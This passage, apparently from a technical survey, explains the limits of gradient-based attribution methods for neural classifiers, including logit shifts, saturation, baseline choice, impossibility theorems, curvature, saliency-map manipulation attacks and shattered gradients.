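On the boundary, $f = 0$, so the second term vanishes and the gradient still points along the normal. Away from the boundary, the second term grows with $f$, so the distortion can be largest where the classifier is most confident.

A slowly varying factor can distort the gradient as much as a fast ripple. Multiplying the linear score by $e^{2 - x_1}$ gives a gradient of $(0, 1)$ at $(2, 1)$, so feature 1 appears irrelevant, although it has three times the weight of feature 2 in the boundary normal. For any input $x$ off the boundary and any vector $v$, multiplying $f(z)$ by $e^{a\cdot(z - x)}$, with $a = (v - \nabla f(x))/f(x)$, makes the gradient at $x$ equal to $v$ without moving the boundary.

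The score therefore has to be smooth all the way from the input to the boundary. The angle bound requires this, since $L$ must hold along the whole segment. For the rippled score, $L$ is above 2,000 on that segment, so the bound allows any direction. Knowing that the score is roughly linear overall doesn't help either. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient of a differentiable function at a point is uninformative if all one knows is that the function stays within $\varepsilon$ of some linear function, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

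Rescaling changes the model's probabilities, so perhaps the two maps should differ. With two classes, for example, the ripple raises the probability at $(2, 1)$ from 0.953 to 0.984. A different construction keeps even the probabilities the same.

### The same probabilities with different logit gradients

The shift introduced earlier adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, which changes the logit gradients but not the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude from this that a single logit and its gradient mean nothing on their own.

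*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) demonstrates this on Grad-CAM, a popular method that differentiates a class's score with respect to the feature maps of a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over each feature map, uses the averages as weights in a sum of the maps, and enlarges the result into a heatmap. Lerma and Lucas added the same quantity to all the logits of VGG19, a 19-layer ImageNet classifier. The quantity was ten times the summed activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. The probabilities stayed identical, and heatmaps based on them did not change. The logit-based heatmap for "soccer ball" moved from the ball to the upper-left corner of the photograph, and the one for "maze" on the same photograph moved there too.

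Further training would not undo the alteration, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. But the demonstration covers only a few images and doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a harmful shift.

### Do logit gradients describe the data?

If logit gradients can be anything, it is puzzling that those of ordinary networks often resemble the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits contain an implicit model of the data. For equally common classes, define

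$$p(x \mid y = i) \propto e^{z_i(x)}.$$

Bayes' rule then recovers the softmax probabilities, and $\nabla z_i$ is the gradient of the log-density of class $i$. This holds by definition for any logits. The hypothesis is that gradients look meaningful when the implicit density is close to the class's real image distribution. On this reading, adding $g$ changes which images the model assigns high density but not how it distinguishes classes, and the logit difference removes this shared term.

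Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using an 18-layer ResNet and three training penalties. Score matching moves the logit gradients toward the gradient of the data's log-density. In practice it penalises long gradients and lowers the trace of the input Hessian (the sum of its diagonal entries). Anti-score-matching raises the trace, and gradient-norm regularisation penalises only the length of the gradient. They judged the implicit densities with the GAN-test, in which they started from random inputs, used gradient ascent to increase the logit of a class, and had a separately trained network classify the results.

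| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-norm regularisation | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradient ranked lowest with the image's mean value and measured accuracy. The score-matched and gradient-norm networks retained the most accuracy and the anti-score-matched network the least. Because regularised networks may simply tolerate replaced pixels better, they also used all four networks' gradients to choose which pixels to replace when testing the standard network. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-norm networks again did better than the standard network's own.

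These results fit the hypothesis, but they support it only weakly. Gradient-norm regularisation does not target density, yet it beat score matching on the GAN-test. The standard network's implicit density was higher for noisy images than for real ones, which counts against the claim that standard networks have structured gradients because they have learned the data density. Smoothness alone might explain the results just as well, because the penalties change the smoothness of the logits as well as the implicit density. Score matching shortens the gradients, and anti-score-matching adds curvature.

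Srinivas and Fleuret do not establish why ordinary training would align the two densities, but mention that stochastic gradient descent may itself favour gradients with small norms. They also conjecture that score matching acts much like adversarial training, which would be consistent with robust models' gradients resembling the data. They advise avoiding logit gradients or, failing that, using them only with regularised models.

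### Which score to differentiate

Dividing the gradient of the probability $y_c$ by $y_c$ itself gives the gradient of the log-probability:

$$\nabla \log y_c = \sum_i y_i\,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_i).$$

The gradients of a class's probability and its log-probability point in the same direction at any one input, so their saliency maps look identical after normalisation, but the gradients differ in length. When the probability is 0.001, its gradient is a thousand times shorter than the gradient of the log-probability, so the log-probability is better suited to studying why the model rejected a class. The log-probability of the correct class is also the negative of the training loss, so its gradient measures how each feature affects the loss.

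| Score | Adding $g$ to all logits | At high confidence | Rival classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit $z_a$ | Adds $\nabla g$ | Softmax does not shrink it | None |
| Logit difference $z_a - z_b$ | No effect | Softmax does not shrink it | One, which the user picks |
| Log-probability $\log y_a$ | No effect | Shrinks with $1 - y_a$ | All, weighted by probability |
| Probability $y_a$ | No effect | Shrinks with $y_a(1 - y_a)$ | All, weighted by probability |

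Suppose a network assigns 0.90 to "Labrador retriever", 0.08 to "English foxhound" and 0.02 to "tabby cat". The gradient of the Labrador probability is 0.09 times a weighted average of the gradients of two logit differences, Labrador minus foxhound (weight 0.8) and Labrador minus cat (weight 0.2). That is a sensible answer to "why a Labrador?", but it is generally not perpendicular to either boundary. An attribution map based on the logit difference between Labrador and foxhound concerns a single boundary, but the user has to choose which class to compare with Labrador. If the comparison is always with the second-placed class, the map can change abruptly when another class moves into second place.

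The same weighting applies to Grad-CAM. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the probability heatmap, before Grad-CAM's final step of removing negative values, as

$$E_c^{\text{post}} = p^c\sum_{k\neq c}p^k\,(E_c^{\text{pre}} - E_k^{\text{pre}}),$$

where $p^k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $E_k^{\text{pre}}$ is its logit heatmap. A region that raises the logits of two likely classes equally cancels out between them. In a picture with two animals, this can stop the map for one from lighting up the other.

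Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, compared the options on nine ImageNet networks. They moved every pixel by at most 0.003 in the direction of each gradient's sign. Following the logit gradient mainly raised the logit, while following the gradient of either the logit difference to the top rival or the weighted contrast that corresponds to the probability raised the probability and the accuracy. These results are almost guaranteed, since a small step along a quantity's gradient raises that quantity.

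Eriksson and colleagues ran a more informative masking test on bird photographs in which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions that Grad-CAM marked as positive for that class and blurred the rest. That class's share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with the logit heatmap and to 0.759 with the probability heatmap. So the contrast highlighted regions that separate the two species.

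Researchers do not agree on a general rule for choosing between logits and probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found, contrary to the advice of Lerma and Lucas, that Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities and integration methods did better with logits, while neither score was consistently better for plain-gradient methods. An attribution map is hard to interpret unless its caption names the score used.

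### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

With two classes, the probability is the sigmoid of the logit difference $f$, $\sigma(f) = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$. Its slope falls by a factor of about 750, from 0.25 at $f = 0$ to 0.000335 at $f = 8$, where the probability is 0.9997. A saliency map of the probability at $f = 8$ is therefore almost black, although the features that raised $f$ from 0 to 8 are responsible for the whole prediction.

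Small ripples can also dominate the gradient of a nearly flat score. A ripple of height 0.00001 and frequency 1000 has a slope of up to 0.01, thirty times the slope of the sigmoid at 8. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that small noise left over from training can dominate the gradient of the loss in the same way, even in a fairly smooth model, because that gradient is also close to zero for confident predictions.

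Integrated Gradients produces attributions that add up to the full change in output between a baseline and the input, even when the gradient at the input is close to zero. For a path from $f = 0$ to $f = 8$, they add up to $0.9997 - 0.5 = 0.4997$. If $f$ rises evenly, 96% of that total comes from the first half of the path, where $f$ is below 4, so the division among the features reflects gradients near the baseline much more than gradients near the input. The baseline must also lie outside the saturated region, because the total is only 0.002 if the path starts from $f = 6$.

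Integrating also changes what the attributions measure. At $f = 8$, they explain the rise in probability from the baseline, but lowering $f$ by 1 from there reduces the probability by only 0.0006. A small change to a feature with a large attribution may therefore have almost no effect. Integrating the logit difference avoids the sigmoid and spreads the weight more evenly along the path. However, a network can also saturate internally, as the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ does, and then the logit difference is flat too.

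### The same function with a different input encoding

Multiplying a gradient by the input makes the attribution depend on where each feature's zero is, however smooth the boundary. In the linear classifier, suppose we store feature 1 as $u = x_1 - 2$. The score becomes $3u + x_2 + 2$, and the input $(2, 1)$ becomes $(0, 1)$. The classifier makes the same decisions, and its gradient is still $(3, 1)$. But gradient times input changes from $(6, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$, and so does Integrated Gradients if the baseline is $(0, 0)$ in both cases.

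In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two versions of a small fully connected network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One took pixel values between 0 and 1, the other between −1 and 0. They adjusted the first-layer biases to cancel the shift, so both versions had identical outputs and 98.3% accuracy. The raw gradients matched exactly, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gave different heatmaps for the two versions. Averaging either method over noisy copies of the input did not remove the difference.

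Integrated Gradients fails here because of the choice of baseline. A zero baseline is black in one encoding and white in the other, so the two heatmaps measure the digit against different images. Kindermans and colleagues got matching heatmaps with a black baseline, which they defined as a uniform image at the lowest pixel value. This baseline also failed when they shifted the data by a checkered pattern instead of a constant, and the checks appeared in the attribution. Applying the same shift to the baseline as to the data keeps the difference between them the same at every pixel, so the attributions don't change. Gradient times input has no baseline to shift, so its values depend on a choice of encoding that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

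### What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

Even with an agreed encoding and baseline, a much larger limitation remains. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) considers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness is measured here against the model's average output over one or more baseline inputs. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages the effect of revealing a feature over many combinations of the others.

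To see what goes wrong, take one feature $t$, with the input at 0 and the baseline at −1, and compare two models:

$$A(t) = t^2 + 1.5t, \qquad B(t) = -t^2 - 0.5t.$$

$A$ and $B$ are both 0 at the input and −0.5 at the baseline, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 0.5 in each. But at the input, $A$ rises at a rate of 1.5, while $B$ falls at a rate of 0.5. Someone who takes the positive attribution as a reason to increase the feature will be right about $A$ and wrong about $B$. By linearity, the example extends to inputs with many features, because a model may depend on just one of them.

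The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and must decide which of two behaviours the model shows as feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. The user might want to know, for example, whether the output rises or falls. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first behaviour when it is the true one, in the worst case over all models that show it. Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second is true. For any complete and linear method,

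$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip that ignores the attribution gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that some of the baseline's values for the feature lie more than $\delta$ from the input's value. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains functions that follow either behaviour within $\delta$ of the input and continue outside that range in two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption. The proof copies the chosen behaviour near the input, then adjusts the function outside that range until the attribution takes any desired value.

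The theorem is about how little a user can infer from the attributions a method produces. It can be mistaken for a proof that the desired properties contradict each other, as when Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Integrated Gradients does satisfy completeness and linearity.

A better objection is that the guarantee concerns the worst model in a rich class, and trained networks may be far from the worst. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with experiments and a result about averages. The result considers the functions $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable baselines, a complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

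The researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range. They tested whether each attribution could predict if the output was higher when the feature was above or below its current value, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to outputs near the input) did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to chance.

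The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel. People usually use a heatmap to find important regions, and it might identify one without predicting the effect of any single pixel in it.

### Whether a limit on curvature helps

Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues give a positive result instead: for small enough changes in a feature, the gradient perfectly separates models whose output moves by at most $\delta\varepsilon/2$ from models whose output moves by more than $\delta\varepsilon$. As stated, the result uses one $\delta$ for a whole class of differentiable models, which can't be right in general. The function $2\varepsilon\alpha^2/\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the change in the feature, has zero slope at the input but reaches $2\delta\varepsilon$ at $\alpha = \delta$, so the gradient at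 the input cannot separate it from a constant.

A shared limit on curvature solves this problem. If the gradient of every model in the class has Lipschitz constant $L$, the linear approximation is off by at most $L\delta^2/2$, and the gradient separates the two groups whenever $\delta \le \varepsilon/(2L)$. With $L = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the gradient separates them for changes up to 0.1.

Integrated Gradients benefits much less. Bilodeau and colleagues note that a limit on how steep the models are doesn't escape the theorem, since the proof still works with gently sloping pieces. A limit on curvature does exclude the sharp bends in their construction. But $A$ and $B$ have no sharp bends, and the rate at which their slopes change is only 2. What matters is curvature multiplied by the distance $D$ from the baseline to the input. Dividing each attribution by the distance its feature travelled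 gives the average gradient along the path, and

$$\|\text{average gradient} - \nabla f(x)\| \le \tfrac{1}{2}LD.$$

For both $A$ and $B$, the right-hand side is 1. The average slope is 0.5 and the slopes at the input are 1.5 and −0.5, so the actual gaps are also exactly 1.

For photographs, $D$ is large. An image with 150,000 colour values that average 0.5 is more than 190 away from a black baseline. Wang and colleagues found boundary points at an average distance of 0.548 for the standard ImageNet network. $L$ would have to be about 350 times smaller to give the same guarantee over the longer distance. Using a nearby baseline reduces the error, but it also changes what the attributions explain.

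Günther and colleagues used a different approach and reached a compatible conclusion, that gradient explanations are uninformative if the size of the gradient is limited but its rate of change is not. Instead of limiting the whole function, the developer can publish the gradient with a radius and a guaranteed limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. This is informative even if the model is rough elsewhere. However, any reduction in complexity counts as "informative", which is a weak standard. They prove these results for plain gradients and expect that Integrated Gradients might behave differently because its paths cross larger regions.

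If the question is precise enough, one can also answer it by querying the model directly instead of computing an attribution. For a model whose output never changes faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to check whether changing ten features by up to 5% can alter the output by more than 1%, with perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity. In the worst case, the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works for a ten-pixel watermark but not for a whole photograph.

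### Impossibility results for simpler models

Later work shows that correlated features, as well as rich models, can make attributions unreliable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of collinear features (features that are close to linear combinations of one another) can be faithful, complete and stable from one trained model to another all at once.

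Smoothness can even make an attribution less useful. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for some continuous functions, no attribution can both vary continuously with the input and always point toward a change that achieves the desired outcome. Suppose a lender accepts applicants when $x^2 \ge 1$, and an applicant can change $x$ by at most 1. At $x = 0.1$ only an increase leads to acceptance, and at $x = -0.1$ only a decrease does. An attribution that always points toward acceptance must therefore jump from negative to positive at $x = 0$. The gradient of the smooth score $x^2 - 1$ instead passes continuously through zero there, so it gives the applicant no direction.

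## How curvature and depth make attributions change between nearby inputs

A gradient attribution can be correct at one input and very different a short distance away. For a small step $e$ and a twice-differentiable score, the gradient at the new input is approximately

$$\nabla f(x + e) \approx \nabla f(x) + He,$$

where $H$ is the input Hessian at $x$. The size of the change depends on the direction of the step. A step of length $r$ along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\xi$ changes the gradient by $|\xi|r$. The attribution therefore changes most along the leading eigenvector, whose eigenvalue has the greatest absolute value.

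The same step changes the score by only about $\xi r^2/2$ if the leading eigenvector is perpendicular to the gradient. For example, $f = 3x_1 + 20x_2^2$ has a score of 3 and a gradient of $(3, 0)$ at $(1, 0)$. The leading eigenvector points along $x_2$, with an eigenvalue of 40. Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 changes the gradient to $(3, 4)$, so feature 2 goes from zero attribution to a larger attribution than feature 1, while the score rises only to 3.2.

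With higher curvature, a smaller step produces such a change, and the score changes less. A step of length $\|\nabla f\|/|\xi|$ adds a sideways component as long as the gradient itself and changes the score by $\|\nabla f\|^2/(2|\xi|)$. In the example, the step length is 0.075 and the score change is 0.11. Doubling the eigenvalue $\xi$ would halve both.

Random steps are much less effective when there are many features. A step of length $r$ in a random direction changes the gradient by a root-mean-square amount of

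$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{\xi_1^2 + \dots + \xi_d^2}{d}}.$$

If an image has 150,000 colour values and the Hessian has 100 eigenvalues of equal size and the rest zero, a random step changes the gradient only 2.6% as much as the step of the same length that changes it most. So an attribution map can be stable under ordinary noise but still easy to change on purpose.

### The first attacks on saliency maps

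*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) introduced attacks designed to change a model's explanation without changing its prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou call an explanation fragile if an image that looks the same and gets the same label can receive a substantially different attribution map. They attacked saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, using 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They scaled every map to sum to one so that only relative importance counted.

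One attack lowered the share of attribution on the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. A targeted version raised the attribution in a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, it moved the focus of all three kinds of map from the truck to a cloud above it. To find these changes to the images, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with softplus, then tested the altered images on the original network. The predicted labels stayed the same and the confidence did not change significantly.

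The attacks were far more effective than random noise, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack. But random noise also disturbed the maps. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every colour value by 8 levels out of 255, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three methods. About 2% would stay by chance, since the images have roughly 50,000 pixels.

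This overlap makes the maps look less stable than they do to the eye, because a bright spot that moves by one pixel counts as a complete miss. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise changed local pockets of the maps but did not substantially change their overall shape. The result is a problem for anyone who cares about individual pixels, but much less of one for someone who only wants to know which part of the photograph mattered.

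The noise was also larger than 8/255 per value suggests. Moving 150,000 values by that much is a Euclidean step of about 12, more than 20 times the average distance of 0.548 from photographs to the boundary points found for a standard ResNet-50. The label stays the same because a random direction rarely leads to the boundary. The Hessian at the original image may not predict the gradient well that far away.

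### Does the number of pixels explain the fragility?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to nonlinearity combined with the large number of input features. Their argument uses the simplest nonlinear model, a single unit $S = g(w^\top x)$. If a perturbation moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, each feature's importance changes by the same relative amount,

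$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)},$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For weights of fixed Euclidean length spread evenly over $d$ features, that sum grows as $\sqrt d$. It would be about seven times larger for ImageNet photographs than for CIFAR-10 images. The growth comes from the rule that limits the change to each pixel, because the permitted step gets longer in Euclidean terms as pixels are added.

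The single-unit model cannot explain the experiments, though. In that model, the importance of every feature changes by the same factor, so a map scaled to sum to one does not change. The perturbation also changes the score as much as any perturbation of that size can, whereas the attacks did not change the prediction. Relative importance can change only if the network has several units that respond to different directions.

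In a network with more than one layer, the direction that most affects the map can differ from the one that most affects the score. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between these directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and describe them as orthogonal. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 colour values are also typically within about a degree of perpendicular, so this result needs no special explanation. But because the directions are nearly perpendicular, an attacker can change the map a lot without changing the score.

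Ghorbani and colleagues found CIFAR-10 maps more robust than ImageNet maps, as the argument predicts, but later results fit it less well. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) attacked gradient times input on three datasets. Averaged over limits of 2 to 16 levels on the change to each pixel, the rank correlation between the original and altered maps was about 0.62 on CIFAR-10 (32 pixels wide), 0.75 on flower photographs (64 pixels) and 0.58 on ImageNet (224 pixels). CIFAR-10 and the flowers used the same architecture, yet the flower maps were more stable even though those images have four times as many pixels. The number of pixels matters less than the curvature of the particular network.

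### Making one image's map match another's

Dombrowski and colleagues reproduced an entire unrelated map, whereas the targeted attack on the truck photograph only moved attribution into a region. They picked two random ImageNet photographs and computed a map for one to use as the target. An optimiser then adjusted the pixels of the other to bring its map closer to the target, with a penalty for changing the network's outputs. In one example, a picture of a dog ended up with the map of a cat. In another, the map contained the sentence "this explanation was manipulated".

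They ran this on VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, with 100 images for each of six methods. Three were the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The others were:

- Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values as it passes back through the ReLUs.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the units of each earlier layer in proportion to their contributions.
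- Pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data before propagating backwards.

All six methods produced maps that closely resembled the unrelated target, and the altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals. The predicted classes stayed the same, and the outputs as a whole changed by a median of about 0.001. This is a much stronger result than scrambling the maps, because a user may notice noise but gets no warning that a plausible map is wrong.

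### Curvature and the turning of the gradient

Because the outputs stay almost constant, the original and altered images lie nearly on the same surface of equal score. The gradient is perpendicular to that surface, so the change in the attribution map means the surface curves sharply between the two images.

To measure this, Dombrowski and colleagues scale the gradient to length one, $n = \nabla f/\|\nabla f\|$, which leaves relative importance unchanged. They then consider how fast $n$ turns as a point moves along the surface. The rate depends on the direction of movement, and it is described by a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. A plane has principal curvatures of zero, and a sphere of radius $R$ has principal curvatures of size $1/R$ everywhere. If $\kappa_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value in the region, then for two points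 $p$ and $q$ on the surface,

$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\kappa_{\max}|\,d(p,q) \le b\,C\,d(p,q),$$

where $d(p,q)$ is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface, $b$ is the sharpness of the network's softplus functions and $C$ depends on its weights.

The first inequality comes from adding up the turning along the path, which happens at a rate of at most $|\kappa_{\max}|$. For the second, Dombrowski and colleagues differentiate the network twice. The second derivative of softplus contains a factor of $b$, so the norm of the Hessian is at most $b$ times a constant that depends on the weights. Dividing by the length of the gradient gives a bound on the curvature. The theorem therefore assumes that this length never falls below some fixed positive value.

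The path along the surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two images. On a tightly folded surface, two images that look identical may be far apart along the surface, which is the distance the theorem uses.

A smoothed version of the earlier kinked classifier makes the role of $b$ concrete. Replace its ReLU with softplus, so that

$$f(x) = x_1 + 2 - 4\,\mathrm{softplus}_b(x_2 - 1).$$

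The gradient still turns by 76 degrees across the whole bend. The table gives the highest curvature of a surface of equal score and how far the gradient turns, in degrees, along that surface as $x_2$ rises from 0.75 to 1.25.

| $b$ | Highest curvature | Turn of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 6° |
| 10 | 3.2 | 58° |
| 50 | 16 | 76° |
| 100 | 32 | 76° |

The bound grows in proportion to $b$, but the actual turn soon stops growing. A sharper bend is also narrower, and once it fits inside the step, sharpening it further has no effect. Halving $b$ from 100 to 50 therefore halves the bound but leaves the attribution change the same. Lowering $b$ reduces the change only when the bend becomes wide compared with the step, and softplus smoothing relies on this widening.

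For a ReLU network, the theorem gives no finite bound, since $b$ is infinite and the surfaces have sharp edges. The maps can still differ by at most 2, because they are unit vectors. The theorem also covers only the plain gradient, so it doesn't explain why the attack worked on layer-wise relevance propagation and the other methods.

### What a Lipschitz constant guarantees

The curvature theorem applies only to inputs with equal scores, while limits on the gradient itself cover movement in any direction. Wang and colleagues tried to derive such a limit from the model's steepness. If the score never changes faster than $M$ per unit of distance, every gradient has length at most $M$, so two gradients can differ by at most $2M$. They conclude that the saliency map's stability constant is proportional to $M$.

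Their proof doesn't support that conclusion, because it limits only the size of the change, not its rate. It divides $2M$ by the distance between the two inputs, which can be arbitrarily small. Both the rippled line and ReLU networks are counterexamples, since their slopes are limited but can change abruptly.

Their result about the Hessian is closer to what stability requires. Within a distance $\delta$ of the input, the gradient changes by at most about

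$$\delta\,\max_i|\xi_i|,$$

where the $\xi_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian at the input. This treats the Hessian as constant over the whole distance, and the error can be enormous. In the smoothed classifier with $b = 1000$, the Hessian at $(0, 0.9)$ is zero for all practical purposes, but moving up by 0.2 changes the gradient by 4. An exact guarantee needs the gradient Lipschitz constant $L$ for the whole region instead. Penalties on the eigenvalues during training can only check the Hessian at a limited number of points.

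The same constant helps to explain why Integrated Gradients is harder to attack than the saliency map. When the input moves by $e$ and the baseline stays fixed, a point that is a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path moves by only $\alpha e$. If $L$ holds throughout the area between the two paths, the average gradient changes by at most

$$\int_0^1 L\,\alpha\,\|e\|\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}L\,\|e\|,$$

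half the limit for the gradient at the input. In the attacks by Wang and colleagues on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, the average rank correlation between original and altered maps was 0.63 for Integrated Gradients, compared with 0.58 for gradient times input. The advantage is real but small.

### Whether a manipulation carries over to other methods

Image changes that alter a saliency map can also disturb other attributions, so a second attribution method may not expose the manipulation. Wang and colleagues searched for changes to 200 ImageNet photographs that altered the saliency map of a normally trained ResNet-50, then computed other attributions for the same altered images. The changes disturbed Integrated Gradients more than methods that average the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

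If two neighbouring inputs lie on opposite sides of a ridge in the score, their gradients differ. The straight paths to them from a distant baseline can also pass through different regions, so their Integrated Gradients attributions can differ too. Because a saliency map and Integrated Gradients can change together, agreement between them is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the image.

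Wang and colleagues take the result as evidence that manipulations transfer less often when the model itself is smooth. But their test compared smoothed and unsmoothed explanations of one model. Averaging reduces the effect of many perturbations, so the smoothed explanations might have changed less even if the model's smoothness had no effect on transfer. A direct test would apply the same attribution methods to models that differ in smoothness.

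### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how similar a deep network's gradients are at typical pairs of inputs, rather than at the worst-case pairs an attack looks for. Their first network mapped one number to one number and had 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer and random, untrained weights. They computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

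With one hidden layer, the derivative looked like a random walk, with similar values at neighbouring inputs. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. Balduzzi and colleagues call such gradients shattered. In a 50-layer network with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the derivative fell between the two.

In a one-layer network, the derivative is a sum of weights, one for each ReLU that is on. A small step switches only a few ReLUs, so most of the sum stays the same. In a deep network, the derivative is a sum over paths that pass through one ReLU per layer. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, but only if all its ReLUs are on. Switching one ReLU adds or removes every path through it, and the number of paths multiplies with each layer.

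At initialisation, the weights are independent and average zero, so the contributions of different paths to the gradient are uncorrelated. The correlation between the gradients at two inputs is then the share of active paths that both have in common. Balduzzi and colleagues assume "typical" pairs of inputs, for which half the ReLUs in each layer are on at each input and a quarter are on at both. Half of the ReLUs that are on at one input are therefore on at the other, so the correlation halves with each layer and is $1/2^L$ after $L$ layers.

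Skip connections let the gradient bypass a layer at every input. If the bypass and the layer contribute equally, the variance of the gradient doubles at each layer, while the covariance between the gradients at two inputs grows by a factor of $1 + \tfrac12$. The correlation between the gradients therefore still decays exponentially with depth, but each layer only multiplies it by $3/4$.

The large improvement comes from combining skip connections with batch normalisation, which rescales the values entering each layer to a standard size. The sum carried by the bypass grows with depth, so the normalised layer $l$ adds only about $1/l$ of the total and removes about $1/(2l)$ of the correlation. The product of these factors falls roughly as $1/\sqrt L$. Multiplying each layer's contribution by a constant such as 0.1 slows the loss further. The formulas give these correlations for typical pairs:

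| Layers | No skip connections | Skip connections alone | With batch normalisation | With batch normalisation, contributions × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 50 | less than 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0000006 | 0.16 | 0.82 |

Batch normalisation has the opposite effect in networks without skip connections. Balduzzi and colleagues found that, without batch normalisation, many ReLUs in the deep layers of these networks were either on for every input or off for every input, so they behaved linearly and did not shatter the gradient. Batch normalisation made most ReLUs active for about half the inputs, which uses the network's capacity better but breaks the gradient into smaller pieces.

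The formulas are misleading as a description of saliency maps because the typical pairs of inputs in the theorem are not close neighbours. For nearby inputs, far more than half of the active ReLUs stay on. If 99% stay on in every layer, the same path-counting argument gives a correlation of 0.79 after 24 layers. If 90% stay on, it gives 0.08. Modest switching in each layer can therefore cause a large loss of correlation in a deep network, but the loss at a given distance depends on how many ReLUs switch.

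### From untrained networks to trained ones

Balduzzi and colleagues also tested convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10 and found that input gradients became more like white noise with depth, much faster in networks without skip connections. These gradients came from different photographs, though. The researchers analysed networks at initialisation and expect shattering to decrease during training. Later papers often omit this qualification when they cite shattering as the reason trained networks have noisy saliency maps.

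Trained networks have gradients that change quickly. The noise test on SqueezeNet showed this on 512 photographs, and Smilkov and colleagues had seen it in the derivatives with respect to a single pixel. But neither experiment compared a network before and after training or varied its depth, so the instability could come from what the network learned, from its random initial weights, or from both.

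Skip connections do not seem to protect trained networks from deliberate manipulation. Dombrowski and colleagues repeated their attack on the plain gradient with AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 and got results comparable to those for VGG-16. ResNet-18 has skip connections and DenseNet-121 passes each layer's output directly to many later layers, while AlexNet and VGG-16 have neither. These results are consistent with the theory of shattering, which concerns average correlation. A network's gradients can be well correlated at most pairs of inputs and still turn sharply in a few directions.

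### Displaced gradients in a weather model

Transformers differ because much of their nonlinearity comes from attention, where each position combines information from the others using weights that depend on the input. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, studied how noise affects gradient maps in weather forecasting. Their model takes a regional map with 21 channels, such as wind at different heights, and predicts the next map. To explain a forecast for the Paris area, they average the predicted values over that area and differentiate the average with respect to one input channel.

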